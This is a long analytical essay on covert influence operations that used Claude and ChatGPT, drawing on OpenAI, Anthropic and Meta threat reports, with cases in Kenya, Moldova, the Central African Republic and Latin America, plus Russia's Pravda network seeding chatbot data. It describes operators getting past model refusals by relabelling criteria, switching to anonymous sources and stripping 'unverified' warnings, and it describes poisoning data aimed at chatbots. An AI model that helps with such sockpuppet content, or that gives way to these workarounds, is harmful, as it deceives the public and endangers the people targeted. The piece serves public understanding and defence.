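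This is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI dismissed its critics as Chinese agents, which it plainly did not do. Linvill's search also supports the report's account of the posts, but the attribution to China is harder to check because it depends on prompts and uploaded documents that outsiders cannot see. *OpenAI Does a Sinophobia*, from the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, had raised this problem before, when NPR covered an earlier threat report with only OpenAI and its employee as sources. China's embassy in Washington told Reuters that it had not read the report but opposed "groundless attacks or smears".

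Nimmo's answer is less convincing on emphasis, because OpenAI devoted a whole report to two failed campaigns. The report calls AI infrastructure "a foundation of US technological leadership", and its conclusion is headed "AI-enabled influence operations come for AI". PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* predicted that such reports would feed the story of foreign interference whatever they concluded. The coverage of X's announcement in August suggests this was right. Walker put the claim that China was fuelling America's anger in the headline, though the article called the opposition "very real" and cited polling as evidence. X's owner, Elon Musk, also has AI businesses that depend on data centres.

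So the objection gives little reason to doubt that the operation happened, but good reason to doubt that it mattered as much as the publicity implied. One could even call OpenAI's report slanted, in the sense that its statements are accurate but its emphasis is self-interested. Unlike the people behind the operation, though, OpenAI put its name on what it wrote, so journalists could point out its interest within hours.

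### Fifty tweets at a time in Kenya

In the Kenyan case, which Anthropic labels GTG-54004, apparently one person used Claude to write about domestic politics. The operator gave Claude a topic, talking points and hashtags, and asked for batches of exactly 50 tweets that looked like spontaneous grassroots comment rather than a coordinated campaign. In several sessions, the batch came with a button for copying all 50 at once.

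Many of the tweets praised Opiyo Wandayi, the energy minister, for stopping a planned increase in the tariff that Kenya Power charges its customers for electricity. Others claimed that the opposition coalition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 general election. Supporters of any government write such things unprompted, and Anthropic does not suggest that the praise of Wandayi was factually wrong.

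The operator had decided on the message before using Claude, and often supplied draft tweets that needed only polishing. Claude made a single talking point read like the remarks of 50 different people. Without it, the operator would have had to write each variation by hand or post copies that anyone could spot.

The same person, under the name "SHANKI" or "Elkins Marketer", used an identical template for retail brands. Claude turned a shop's promotional announcement into a series of tweets that looked spontaneous, with a link in every fifth one. Anthropic notes that agencies in Kenya commonly pay local influencers to promote a message, so politics may have been ordinary commercial work for this marketer. The political tweets favoured the ruling coalition, but Anthropic found no evidence that the government was involved and could not identify a client.

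Shops have reason to want this service, because praise from a customer, who gains nothing by it, is more convincing than praise in an advertisement. A minister benefits in the same way from the gratitude of someone who seems to be an ordinary ratepayer.

Anthropic, which opened its investigation after a tip from OpenAI, rated the operation Category One and concluded that it had failed to reach or influence any real people. The evidence can't establish that, because Anthropic's own description places the tweets among local influencers as well as fake accounts, and influencers and most of their followers are real people. It's safer to say that nobody has found a sign of the tweets spreading further. Anthropic also doesn't give the total number of tweets, so the size of the operation is unknown.

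### A hundred moderate personas

The commercial service that Anthropic disclosed in April 2025 was more elaborate. It ran about 100 personas on Facebook and X in at least four campaigns, apparently for several clients, whom Anthropic did not name. Anthropic thought the messages resembled those of state-affiliated campaigns but could not confirm a link to any government.

The Hacker News (2025) lists the themes, which give some idea of who might have paid:

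| Audience or subject | What the personas promoted |
| --- | --- |
| United Arab Emirates | The country as a better place for business, with criticism of European regulation |
| Europe | Concerns about energy security |
| Iran | Themes of cultural identity |
| Albania | Support for Albanian figures, with criticism of opposition figures in an unnamed European country |
| Kenya | Development projects and particular politicians |

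Many real people hold these moderate positions. A business traveller could easily think that Dubai has less red tape than Brussels. The operators aimed for accounts that would last rather than posts that would go viral, and moderators and other users have few reasons to report an account with moderate opinions.

The operators kept a structured record of each persona's attributes, past interactions and themes, which let them keep the persona consistent across both platforms. When a real user posted something, Claude decided whether the persona should like it, share it, comment on it or ignore it, based on the client's political aims. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that Anthropic considered this the most significant feature of the case. When Claude chose to comment, it wrote the reply in the persona's voice and native language.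 It also wrote prompts for two image generators.

These operators therefore needed the model for more than writing text. The Kenyan marketer could have hired a few students to write tweets, but running 100 characters who each react plausibly to other people's posts, every day and in several languages, would take a staff who could remember what every character had said. Many of the resulting actions, such as likes, contained no text, so a rule against false or inflammatory content doesn't apply to them.

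Press reports on the network's reach often cite "tens of thousands" of authentic accounts, which are the accounts that the personas engaged with. A persona that likes a stranger's post has engaged with that person even if the stranger never notices. Anthropic did not report how many people replied, followed a persona or changed their minds. The figure does not measure influence, but it does show that the service was busy and approached far more people than Linvill could find for the data centre posts.

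### What is wrong with a mild comment that may be true

A comment from a persona states one claim, such as that auction prices have hit their limit, and implies another, that a local resident read the news and was annoyed enough to write. The implied claim is false even when the stated one is accurate, and it may persuade readers more. A neighbour's complaint is a small piece of evidence about how people nearby are coping, and readers have no reason to suspect that a contractor wrote it.

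Hiding the sponsor also matters, because people routinely discount what a seller says about a product. They would presumably do the same with a comment praising the Emirates' business climate if they knew a client had paid for it.

The usual complaint that fake accounts exaggerate support for a view fits the Kenyan tweets, since praise from what seem to be 50 citizens helps a minister more than praise from one marketer. It fits the data centre posts less well. If most Americans already opposed data centres in their area, a few dozen extra opponents hardly exaggerated the opposition. The remaining objection is that the operators and their clients hid their interest in the issue.

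The personas are harder to defend than ordinary pseudonyms because a client decides what views they express. Many honest people post under false names, some of them, such as Chinese dissidents, for excellent reasons, but there is normally one person behind the account who believes what it says and might be talked out of it. Arguing with one of the hundred personas was a waste of time, and the operators had prepared for users who became suspicious. According to The Hacker News, they instructed the accounts to answer accusations of being bots with humour and sarcasm. A user who correctly identified a persona as fake could therefore expect to be mocked in public, in a comment that broke no rule on content.

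Fake campaigners can also make real ones easier to dismiss. In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary accused two local organisations of working for the Chinese government against a huge data centre project. He claimed that one of them, Alliance for a Better Utah, had received millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. WNYC reports that the group's tax documents showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade, and that both groups denied the claim. O'Leary made the accusation before OpenAI published anything about data centres, so OpenAI's report did not prompt it. But a false accusation like this becomes harder to dismiss once people know that some of the supposed Americans complaining online were invented in China.

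## State broadcasters that used a language model as a news desk

People who write for Russian state media already have an audience, whereas the operators behind the data centre posts and the Kenyan tweets had to find one, and there is no sign that they did. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic described four Claude accounts whose users prepared copy for the news agency RIA Novosti, its foreign-language sister service Sputnik, and the television network RT. The user of a fifth account supplied material to a radio station in the Central African Republic.

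### Four accounts inside working newsrooms

All four users fed Claude's output into newsrooms that human editors were already running. Claude did the job of a sub-editor, turning raw material into copy ready for publication.

| Outlet | What the user supplied | What Claude produced | Where it appeared |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sputnik Moldova and RIA Novosti | Romanian and Moldovan news, polls, opposition social media posts | Articles in Russian | A Sputnik Moldova Telegram channel, RIA Novosti and publications that copied it |
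| Sputnik en Español | Material from Telegram channels | Articles in Latin American Spanish | Sputnik en Español and a Telegram channel called A Toda Potencia |
| RT's English-language newsroom | Russian newswires, plus material from the Defence Ministry and the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service | Tickers, captions, voiceover scripts and short headlines | On air, in at least one confirmed case |

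An account linked to Sputnik Africa also produced at least one post that the outlet published on X word for word.

The Moldovan account, used by a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, is the best documented. Mediafax's *Cum a ajuns sondajul despre Ceaușescu de la București la Sputnik* (2026) identifies one of the items as a Romanian opinion poll about Nicolae Ceaușescu, the country's communist dictator until 1989. Any newspaper could have reported the poll, so whatever slant the article had came from choosing that poll and how to frame it.

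One post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had about 2,000 views on Telegram. The RT copy presumably reached many more people, but Anthropic gives no audience figure for it. Anthropic could not determine how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude. It says the model let one employee do the work of a team, but without that share it is impossible to tell whether the outlets published more or just needed fewer staff.

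### How copying imitates confirmation

After the Moldovan articles appeared on Telegram and RIA Novosti, a network of Russian and Moldovan outlets repeated them. Anthropic calls the result "false verification loops". Colun explains in *Un fost redactor-șef al Sputnik Moldova ar fi folosit inteligența artificială* (2026) that the repetition made one piece of information look as if several sources had confirmed it.

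Suppose a newsroom that checks its stories is twice as likely to run a true story as a false one. If four such newsrooms independently run the same story, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of 2⁴, or 16. If three of them copied the fourth, the odds only double. A reader who cannot see the copying overestimates the odds by a factor of eight.

This did little harm with the Ceaușescu poll, which was real, but it matters more when the original post misrepresents its evidence. DFRLab's *Pro-Kremlin actors exploit USAID scrutiny to destabilize Moldova’s pre-election landscape* (2025) traced a story about an American-funded "troll factory" to a Sputnik Moldova post on Telegram. The post quoted selectively from a real American government document. The grant had paid for work to integrate Ukrainian refugees and counter disinformation. Pro-Kremlin channels spread identical or very similar messages,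 sometimes within the same minute, which is too fast for anyone to have checked the document. An operator can do all this without a language model, but a model makes it easier to vary the wording so that the copies look like separate reports.

Some of the former editor's work went well beyond slant. Before Moldova's parliamentary election on 28 September 2025, they used Claude to amplify invented and defamatory claims about President Maia Sandu, which a platform could remove regardless of who posted them. In another case tied to Russian state media, Claude marked claims as unverified, and the user told it to drop the warnings and present everything as confirmed. This change added no new allegations, but it misrepresented what the outlet knew.

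### Radio Lengo Songo

The Central African account belonged to a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital, who ran a daily content operation through Radio Lengo Songo on 98.9 FM. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary company, created and funded the station in 2017. Anthropic thinks the user was the local media coordinator for Politology, Wagner's former influence branch, which the SVR has controlled since late 2023. (Politology also works in Latin America, where it has used a front think tank.)

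The coordinator chose the topic and the talking points, and told Claude to work praise of Russia and criticism of France into the stories and to avoid the formatting habits that give away machine-written text. Most of the stories looked like the work of an ordinary Central African journalist. The operators also traded places on SputnikPro, a Russian training programme for foreign journalists, for airtime on the national broadcaster.

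Claude also helped manage the staff. It drafted a scoring system for articles, a procedure for dismissing employees after three strikes, and employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operators then scored employees' articles and asked Claude whom to keep or fire. When Claude objected to the political weighting, the coordinator gave the criteria neutral names and continued. The scoring may have affected the station's output more than any single script, because reporters who know the criteria will slant their own work.

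Other requests were plainly for fabricated or more harmful content. The coordinator forged letters from the Gendarmerie and the Ministry of Defence, using original design files, and regularly updated files on opposition politicians. The coordinator also asked Claude to name real people as militants, to provoke the security forces into acting against them. Claude refused, and the coordinator then switched to attributing material to anonymous sources.

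That request was dangerous in a country where Wagner's men had already detained people they accused of such things. On 29 May 2024 the station published a photograph of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for an American aid organisation, and called him an American spy. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026), armed Wagner men had seized him three days earlier, and leaked documents list 39 articles about him for which Politology paid a total of $22,750. A court sentenced Figueira to ten years, and the authorities released him in April 2026 on humanitarian grounds. The publicity did not cause the arrest, which came first, but it helped present his detention as the capture of a spy. The investigation mentions no use of AI in that campaign.

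Anthropic opened its own inquiry after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, which had found invoices for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions. OpenAI linked the ChatGPT invoices to a group of accounts, which it suspended. According to All Eyes on Wagner's *The SVR arms Politology with ChatGPT and Claude* (2026), OpenAI said the account users mainly wanted translations, summaries of press reviews and research from public sources. Few companies would block such requests.

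### The model or the transmitter

Anthropic rated the Central African operation Category Four, two grades above LKM Company's network. The rating fits Anthropic's general finding that content reached the widest genuine audiences through state media.

This finding suggests that having an established broadcaster mattered more than using the model. LKM Company also used Claude, but it had to build its outlets from nothing, while Radio Lengo Songo had been on the air for years. The comparison is rough because the two operations differed in country, language and purpose, but it is hard to see how better writing could have made up for LKM Company's lack of an audience.

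Politology had also filled the country's media before its known use of language models. A journalist in Bangui who later exposed the system paid colleagues about $15 to carry stories in local papers, according to PPLAAF's *Russian Disinformation Methods in the Central African Republic*. ADF Magazine adds that he gave 30 smartphones to young people who shared and liked the stories, and paid radio managers to put pro-Russian "experts" on air. Forbidden Stories' *Propaganda Machine* found that the wider network often spent more than $300,000 a month to get articles published. The two AI subscriptions cost a little over €20 a month each. If publication costs that much more than writing, the operators save very little when writing gets cheaper.

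Claude was probably most useful as a substitute for office staff. The coordinator whom All Eyes on Wagner identified was bilingual and had run a translation business, so he could have written French scripts himself. He would have found it harder to write them every day while also drafting contracts, marking reporters' work and keeping files on politicians.

The evidence on reach also has weaknesses. Anthropic based the Category Four rating on daily broadcasts, Telegram channels and pickup by local news outlets, and it gives no listener figures. Category Four requires mainstream media to carry the material uncritically. A station that Wagner set up hardly meets that requirement by broadcasting its owners' scripts, and Politology was paying some of the local outlets. Anthropic's list of state outlets with wide reach also includes satellite and shortwave radio, which it describes elsewhere in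 its report as channels of an Iranian opposition movement in exile, so owning a transmitter may matter more for reach than belonging to a state.

### What was covert

A declared state broadcaster may lawfully publish slanted news in many countries. The European Union is an exception because it blocked RT and Sputnik shortly after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, as The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) recounts. The block applies to the broadcasters whatever they publish, so it covers an accurate weather report as well as a false story about Ukraine.

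RT's viewers knew whose channel they were watching, and readers of the post on Sputnik Africa's own X account knew who had published it. Few people would expect either outlet to name the software behind a caption or post. The people using Claude tried to hide their identities, which deceived Anthropic but not the audience. Under the narrower definition of an influence operation, which requires concealment from the public, these two accounts produced open propaganda.

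In Moldova, reports that seemed independent had a hidden common origin. In Latin America, A Toda Potencia passed for authentic local commentary while a Sputnik presenter and producer secretly supervised the contractor who supplied it. All of Radio Lengo Songo's output was covert, because a foreign state directed what listeners took for a local station. The operators of the fake site Malaysia Pulse republished articles from Sputnik and China's Xinhua agency without naming either agency, which made Sputnik's open propaganda covert.

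Anthropic's definition treats concealment as typical but not essential, so Anthropic can still include RT. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) goes further. It defines an information operation as a coordinated attempt by one state to influence opinion in another, and it monitors declared and covert outlets together. One of its examples is the claim that Ukraine cannot win, a prediction that cannot yet be true or false. Under this definition, slanted text makes up much more of the total because state broadcasters publish so much of it.

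### The Pravda network and chatbots

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites run from Moscow. It produces nothing original and republishes material from state outlets and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots* says it published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. That is nearly 10,000 a day, more than the known total for LKM Company's seventy sites. Yet one Pravda site had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, according to an estimate cited by The Decoder, a technology news site. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, suggested in February 2025 that the network was aimed at chatbots, a tactic it called "LLM grooming".

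The best-known evidence that this works is NewsGuard's test of March 2025. NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that about a third of the answers repeated the falsehoods. It later found a case involving Moldova's president, Maia Sandu. Euronews (2025) reports that the network's Romanian-language site published an article about Sandu's supposed drug addiction, with the logo of the American Psychological Association, and that ChatGPT used the network's articles as evidence.

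Al Jazeera's *Is Russia really 'grooming' Western AI?* disputes NewsGuard's figure of a third. NewsGuard did not release its prompts, and two-thirds of them were designed to provoke falsehoods or presented the falsehoods as fact. NewsGuard also counted toward that figure answers that warned users to treat a claim with caution because it was unverified.

*LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower result. The team put 13 prompts about Kremlin-linked claims to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern. According to an article from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025), 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites. Alyukov and colleagues attribute those references to data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little from reliable sources. Their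 appendix, *References to Pravda domains by prompt type*, fits this explanation. Fact-checkers had widely covered the claim that Zelensky banned Trump's social network Truth Social, and a question about it drew no links to Pravda sites.

The two results are compatible because NewsGuard measured how chatbots respond when someone pushes them towards the network's false stories, while Alyukov and colleagues used a small set of more varied questions. Neither study measured how often real users ask about these topics, so the effect on the public could be smaller than either percentage suggests. But users who ask in a language with few reliable news sites may be more exposed. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media of all kinds supplied up to 17.8 per cent of the web data available for training models in Uyghur.

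Both tests also checked for false claims, but much of what the network republishes is merely slanted, so a chatbot could absorb that slant and still pass. The closest evidence is a 2026 study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, summarised by Quelle and colleagues. Models gave more favourable ratings to governments with tighter control of the media when the question was in the country's own language. This suggests that state media influences models through their training data, but mainly through what governments produce for their own citizens. It does not show that the Pravda network can influence answers in English or German in the same way.

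Developers can remove the network's sites from their training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a model whose developers removed them along with other domains under EU sanctions. But a chatbot that searches the web can still find the sites. The Insider reports that in a 2026 investigation by Reporters Without Borders, most chatbots gave users access to content from Russian outlets under EU sanctions.

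## A front think tank and seven invented journalists

Operators who don't own a broadcaster can still reach an established audience by getting a real newspaper, school or politician to carry their material. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes two groups that did this. OpenAI put the Russian group, which it calls "Dark Clark", in Category Five of the Breakout Scale, and the articles of the Iranian group, "Bogus Bylines", in Category Four. Few of the campaigns OpenAI tracks rise above Category Two, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) notes that these were the first OpenAI had reported as high-impact.

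### The Social Research Center

The Dark Clark operators worked from Russia and mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, though some of their work concerned domestic politics in Argentina and Bolivia. They appear to have used a persona called Mia Clark to control an organisation called the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and on India's relations with the region, according to *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026).

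"Clark" hired the researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*. The centre published more than 60 articles, most of which seem to have been the staff's own research. OpenAI thinks the staff worked in good faith and did not know that Russians employed them. By contrast, the contracts drafted for Radio Lengo Songo explicitly required loyalty to Russia.

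It is hard to see how research on the Indian diaspora would hurt Ukraine. The operators may have wanted a respectable record to use later, as CopyCop's operators used ordinary news as cover for planted stories. That is a guess, and the centre may instead have had a second purpose that OpenAI did not discover.

ChatGPT had little to do with this research. Dark Clark counts as an AI-enabled operation largely because its operators used ChatGPT for paperwork. They used it mainly to write reports to an unnamed superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign content with its models, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). In NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Clemson researcher Darren Linvill said that the operators were using AI as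 a shortcut, as many office workers do, and that it helped get them caught. Their prompts covered wages, hiring and firing, as well as stunts.

### A forged email and a real school event

The operators asked ChatGPT for some fabricated content, including fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. All the public responses in the table were to fabrications, whether or not a model helped make them.

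| Material | Compliant or fabricated | Known public response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More than 60 articles from the Social Research Center | Mostly original research | None known |
| An email in the name of Lima's education authority | Forged | School events, press stories in Peru and Poland, a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament |
| A TikTok video alleging that Ecuador's government used shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine | False claim | A fact-check by Lupa Media |
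| A recording of a Bolivian water company employee predicting a state of emergency and a shut-off in La Paz | Faked | A denial from the Bolivian government |

The operators also faked a recording of Ukraine's consul in Ecuador insulting Ecuadorians, and OpenAI cites further denials by officials in the region.

Dark Clark was rated Category Five because of the Peruvian episode. The operators say that in May 2026 they wrote to schools from an address that seemed to belong to the education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Second World War-era nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Some schools reportedly complied and sent photographs. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one event. After a Polish report about it, a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning the entry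 of people who professed support for Bandera.

The school event at the center of this coverage really took place, because the operators had arranged it. A reporter could have confirmed it by calling the school, and a moderator checking the articles for invented events would have found none. The idea that Ukraine was spreading extremism in Latin America was false, but the evidence against it was in an email that newspaper readers never saw.

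It is uncertain how much credit the operators deserve. OpenAI confirmed that matching stories appeared in the press, but it warns that the operators' claims of impact "cannot be taken at face value", because they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. Lautman gives two examples of dubious credit: a made-up story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against Milei in Buenos Aires. Earlier reports had linked both to Politology, the Russian network behind Radio Lengo Songo. OpenAI could not determine whether the operators belonged to Politology or were claiming another team's work. The Peruvian claim is more believable, because a school in Lima has no obvious reason to feature Bandera unprompted.

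The denials are weaker evidence of a large audience, because a government facing street protests has good reason to deny a rumour about the water supply before many people have heard it. CyberScoop, however, treats the denials as a sign that a story has become too big to ignore.

### Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets

The Iranian operators worked much more like the slanted-content operations described in earlier sections. They used ChatGPT to improve long English articles, mostly about the conflict between the US and Iran, and to write letters offering them to editors. They signed the articles with the names of seven invented journalists, including "Ervin B. Hoskins", "Sophia Gonzalez" and "Noah Lamington". The journalists' biographies usually placed them in the US, and several had social media accounts.

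OpenAI found almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, the earliest from July 2025 and the latest from October 2026. Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) reports that OpenAI had banned all the accounts by August, so at least one article appeared after the bans. The operators may have had articles ready before the bans, or they may have continued without ChatGPT. The name "Michael Harrison" had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, but articles under the operation's bylines kept appearing for another seven months.

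OpenAI could not identify the people responsible. It said the activity resembled a commercial firm's campaign for hire, so headlines that attribute the campaign to Iran claim more than the evidence supports.

### Slant or falsehood in the placed articles

The Jerusalem Post (2026) described the articles as disinformation under a headline about "hoaxes", but its examples are milder than those words suggest. "Noah Lamington" wrote "The Knesset Revolt Netanyahu Couldn't Prevent" for International Policy Digest, which the newspaper says was meant to portray political insecurity in Israel. "Sophia Gonzalez" wrote about diplomacy as a weapon of war for the News Register. "Ericka Feusier" covered insecurity in Iraq and unemployment in America for sites including Eurasia Review and Common Dreams.

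These are ordinary subjects for a columnist, and none of the headlines reports an invented event. CyberScoop, NPR and Antoniuk describe the articles by topic and don't identify a false statement in any of them. Most of the articles were probably slanted and content-compliant, but a line-by-line check could still find made-up figures or quotations. The journalists are certainly invented, as were the citizens credited with the comments.

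Editors have said little in public. Middle East Monitor, a British outlet, did not answer NPR's request for comment. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles there by four of the invented journalists, which would be about a fifth of the known total. The outlet took down the author pages, and on 9 October it published *MEMO statement on articles removed following OpenAI’s report* (2026). In the statement, it refers to "a small number of recent articles", and in the full headline it calls the influence operation "alleged".

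Daily Kos, a progressive American site, told NPR that one of the personas had posted in its community section, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. The section's rules forbid "Pretending to be someone you're not", but the posts were still up when NPR reported on them. No editor had accepted the posts, so saying that the operators "placed" work in Daily Kos slightly overstates their success.

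### The same operators as commenters

The people behind Bogus Bylines also generated batches of comments in Persian and English. They posted more than two dozen series of hostile replies under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language television channel based in Britain, often only minutes apart. Most comments got a few likes, many of them from the operation's own accounts. OpenAI rated the commenting Category Two, two categories below the articles.

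In their internal reports, the operators measured success by the number of views on the posts they had commented under. An unread comment under a video with 500,000 views would count as 500,000 views. OpenAI called this misleading. If the operators had a paying client, these figures probably misled the client most.

The articles did better because real outlets carried them. One outlet had nearly two million followers on Facebook, about 355,000 on X and more than 544,000 on Instagram. OpenAI says that across the 30 covert operations it has exposed in two and a half years, those that placed material in real media tended to reach further than those that relied on fake accounts. The evidence from Radio Lengo Songo fits this pattern. In the think tank operation, the same operators used the same model for both kinds of text.

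The comparison is partly circular, however, because an operation reaches Category Four by being published in established media, whether or not anyone reads the articles. Follower counts are also a poor guide to readership, since only a fraction of followers see any given post. CyberScoop notes that the articles often drew few comments or reactions. Bogus Bylines therefore shows that slanted text written with a model can get past editors, which LKM Company and the Kenyan marketer never attempted, but not that many people read it.

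Linvill thinks the model made a real difference by giving the operators English that read authentically enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which he says an Iranian operation would have struggled to produce a few years ago. OpenAI points to a precedent from 2017, when a Russian campaign invented a journalist called "Alice Donovan", so the method evidently didn't depend on language models. The model probably helped most with volume, by letting operators who write in Persian maintain seven English-language journalist personas at once.

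### The International Burke Institute

Six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had exposed the International Burke Institute, a front that took almost everything it published from other sources. The institute called itself an "expert community" and gave a street address in Israel. Its website, which dates from February 2025, claimed Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky among its experts.

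OpenAI reviewed 36 articles that the site linked to experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One, about the China-Pakistan economic corridor, came from Cambridge University Press, but the institute credited it to a professor at another university. The institute also credited a Migration Policy Institute article on migration governance to an Australian professor of food science, using her real photograph.

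The copied articles are hard to classify because the research in them is still sound, and a moderator would see nothing false in the text, but attributing them to real people who did not write them is fabrication. The lists of experts and partners were also fabricated. Jessica Brandt of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, found at least three of its current and former experts on the site, none of whom had heard of the institute. Brandt writes in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that the site still named UNICEF as a partner after UNICEF had denied the partnership. Meta, which disrupted related activity, found that the operators had also tried to put fabricated papers by fictitious authors on genuine research-hosting sites.

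The institute itself produced a "sovereignty index", with reports that praised Russia and criticised Western countries. One accused France's government of selling the country off in parts. Another described Donald Trump as arriving in Beijing with the highest sovereignty score in the world and then giving some of it away. Giving the United States the top score may have made the criticism more credible, because an index that put Russia first would look like propaganda.

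The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site and replies to Substack users, which typically asked people to follow the institute. They did not use it to write the articles or the country reports. They told the model to remove any sign that they were Russian. Brandt argues that AI spared them the language mistakes that used to expose campaigns. That may be true of the posts, but on the website Germany's former "traffic-light coalition" appeared as the "Svetofor coalition", from the Russian word for a traffic light.

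One operator also used ChatGPT to write German-language posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" (lame duck). The posts criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government, and called for better relations with Russia. Plenty of Germans hold those opinions, and the posts OpenAI describes were slanted rather than fabricated. The operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, so the campaign's audience seems to have come more from the channels than from the front. OpenAI placed the whole campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

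It is still unclear who ran the institute. OpenAI traced the ChatGPT accounts to Russia, but a few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not establish how they were connected to the operators. Ynet's *OpenAI exposes Russian influence campaign built around Israel-based think tank* relays a Der Spiegel report that links the institute to Dor Moriah, an Israeli charity with alleged ties to Russia's Foreign Ministry. Neither organisation answered requests for comment, but the institute published an unsigned statement disputing Le Monde's coverage.

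### What an institution adds to a sentence

The institute's report on Germany called for "an industrial policy that protects jobs, not just stock prices", which any trade unionist could have written. The line would be one stranger's opinion if an anonymous Telegram account posted it, but it looks like the result of research when it comes from an institute that lists Fukuyama and Chomsky.

Few readers can test an argument about industrial policy themselves, so they judge it by who is making it. They assume that an institute checks its work, because it would lose funders and contributors if it published nonsense, and that the scholars on its website would complain. These assumptions are reasonable for a real institute, but the Burke Institute had no reputation to lose and listed scholars without their knowledge.

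An index makes slant even harder to notice because it turns an opinion into a number. Suppose an institute counts foreign military bases and membership of the European Union as lost sovereignty. Most of Western Europe will score badly, even if the institute records every base and treaty correctly. The slant is in the choice of what to count, and someone who sees only the ranking in a social media post can't notice it.

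Bogus Bylines worked differently, because any editor who accepted an article had judged its argument and prose. Both may have been good, but the editor had evidently not checked that the author existed. In Peru, the operators sent schools an email that appeared to come from the authority they normally obey. The schools did not need to find it persuasive as long as they believed it was genuine.

Operators have also tried to make invented outlets seem credible by mentioning them alongside legitimate news organisations. Promotional articles did this for Newstop Africa in an operation OpenAI reported in 2025.

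In these cases, using an existing institution worked better than creating a new one. The Lima email led to events and press coverage within weeks, and the invented journalists got into outlets with large followings. The Burke Institute had been online for about 18 months without attracting much of an audience, and the Social Research Center's 60 articles drew no known public response. A front may need longer than that to work, and both of these were cut short when they were exposed.

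OpenAI assigned all of these grades itself, using its lead investigator's scale. Outsiders can read the press stories in Peru and Poland, but they can't see the prompts and internal reports that connect those stories to Russia. The top grade also depends on the reaction of one member of the European Parliament, a far-right Polish politician who very likely would have disliked Bandera without the Russian forgery.

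## What social media companies remove, and on what grounds

The International Burke Institute's operators ran 24 accounts and Pages on Facebook and Instagram and spent about $6,400 on advertisements there, though at most about 400 accounts followed them. Meta, which owns both platforms, removed all 24 because the operators had lied about who they were. The decision did not depend on whether France was losing its sovereignty, as the institute claimed.

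Meta applied its ban on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The company says in its *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) that it acts on "the deceptive behavior these networks engage in", regardless of what they post or whether they are foreign or domestic.

### Meta's twelve networks

Meta gives figures for 12 networks in the report, including three offshoots of Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it first described in 2022. It removed about 1,900 accounts, Pages and groups from these networks. Meta (2026) told the European Union that it had acted against 1.1 billion fake Facebook accounts in the last quarter of 2025. Most of those were presumably unrelated to politics, so a platform's total for fake accounts is a poor measure of influence operations.

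| Origin | Accounts, Pages and groups removed | Followers | Advertising | Use of AI that Meta describes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| France and Spain, probably for Russian clients | 38 | 184,200 (Pages), 5,400 (Instagram) | $21,400 | No details |
| Israel, for hire | 1,263 | 32,500 (Pages), 248,000 (Instagram) | $100 | Automated comments |
| Russia, aimed at Hungary | 10 | 15,200 (Pages) | $1,400 | Content for fake news sites |
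| Ukraine and Bulgaria | 88 | 500 (Instagram) | None reported | Articles for fake local news sites |
| Iran, aimed at the United States | 35 | 79,400 (Instagram) | None reported | Some of the political content |

Meta found generative AI in every network it describes, but in some the only sign of it was a generated profile photograph, so the networks may not all have published machine-written text.

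The operators of the network from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write articles for fake local news sites, mixed in political material and signed the articles with invented journalists' names. The sites worked much like CopyCop's, but they supported Ukraine's military and attacked politicians seen as pro-Russian. Meta removed the network under the same rule as the Russian networks.

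Meta argues that its defences still work against operations that use AI, because it found these networks through behaviour, technical traces and links between accounts. This argument is reasonable for the networks it caught, but Meta's report would not include a network that had used AI to escape detection.

### A for-hire network run from Israel

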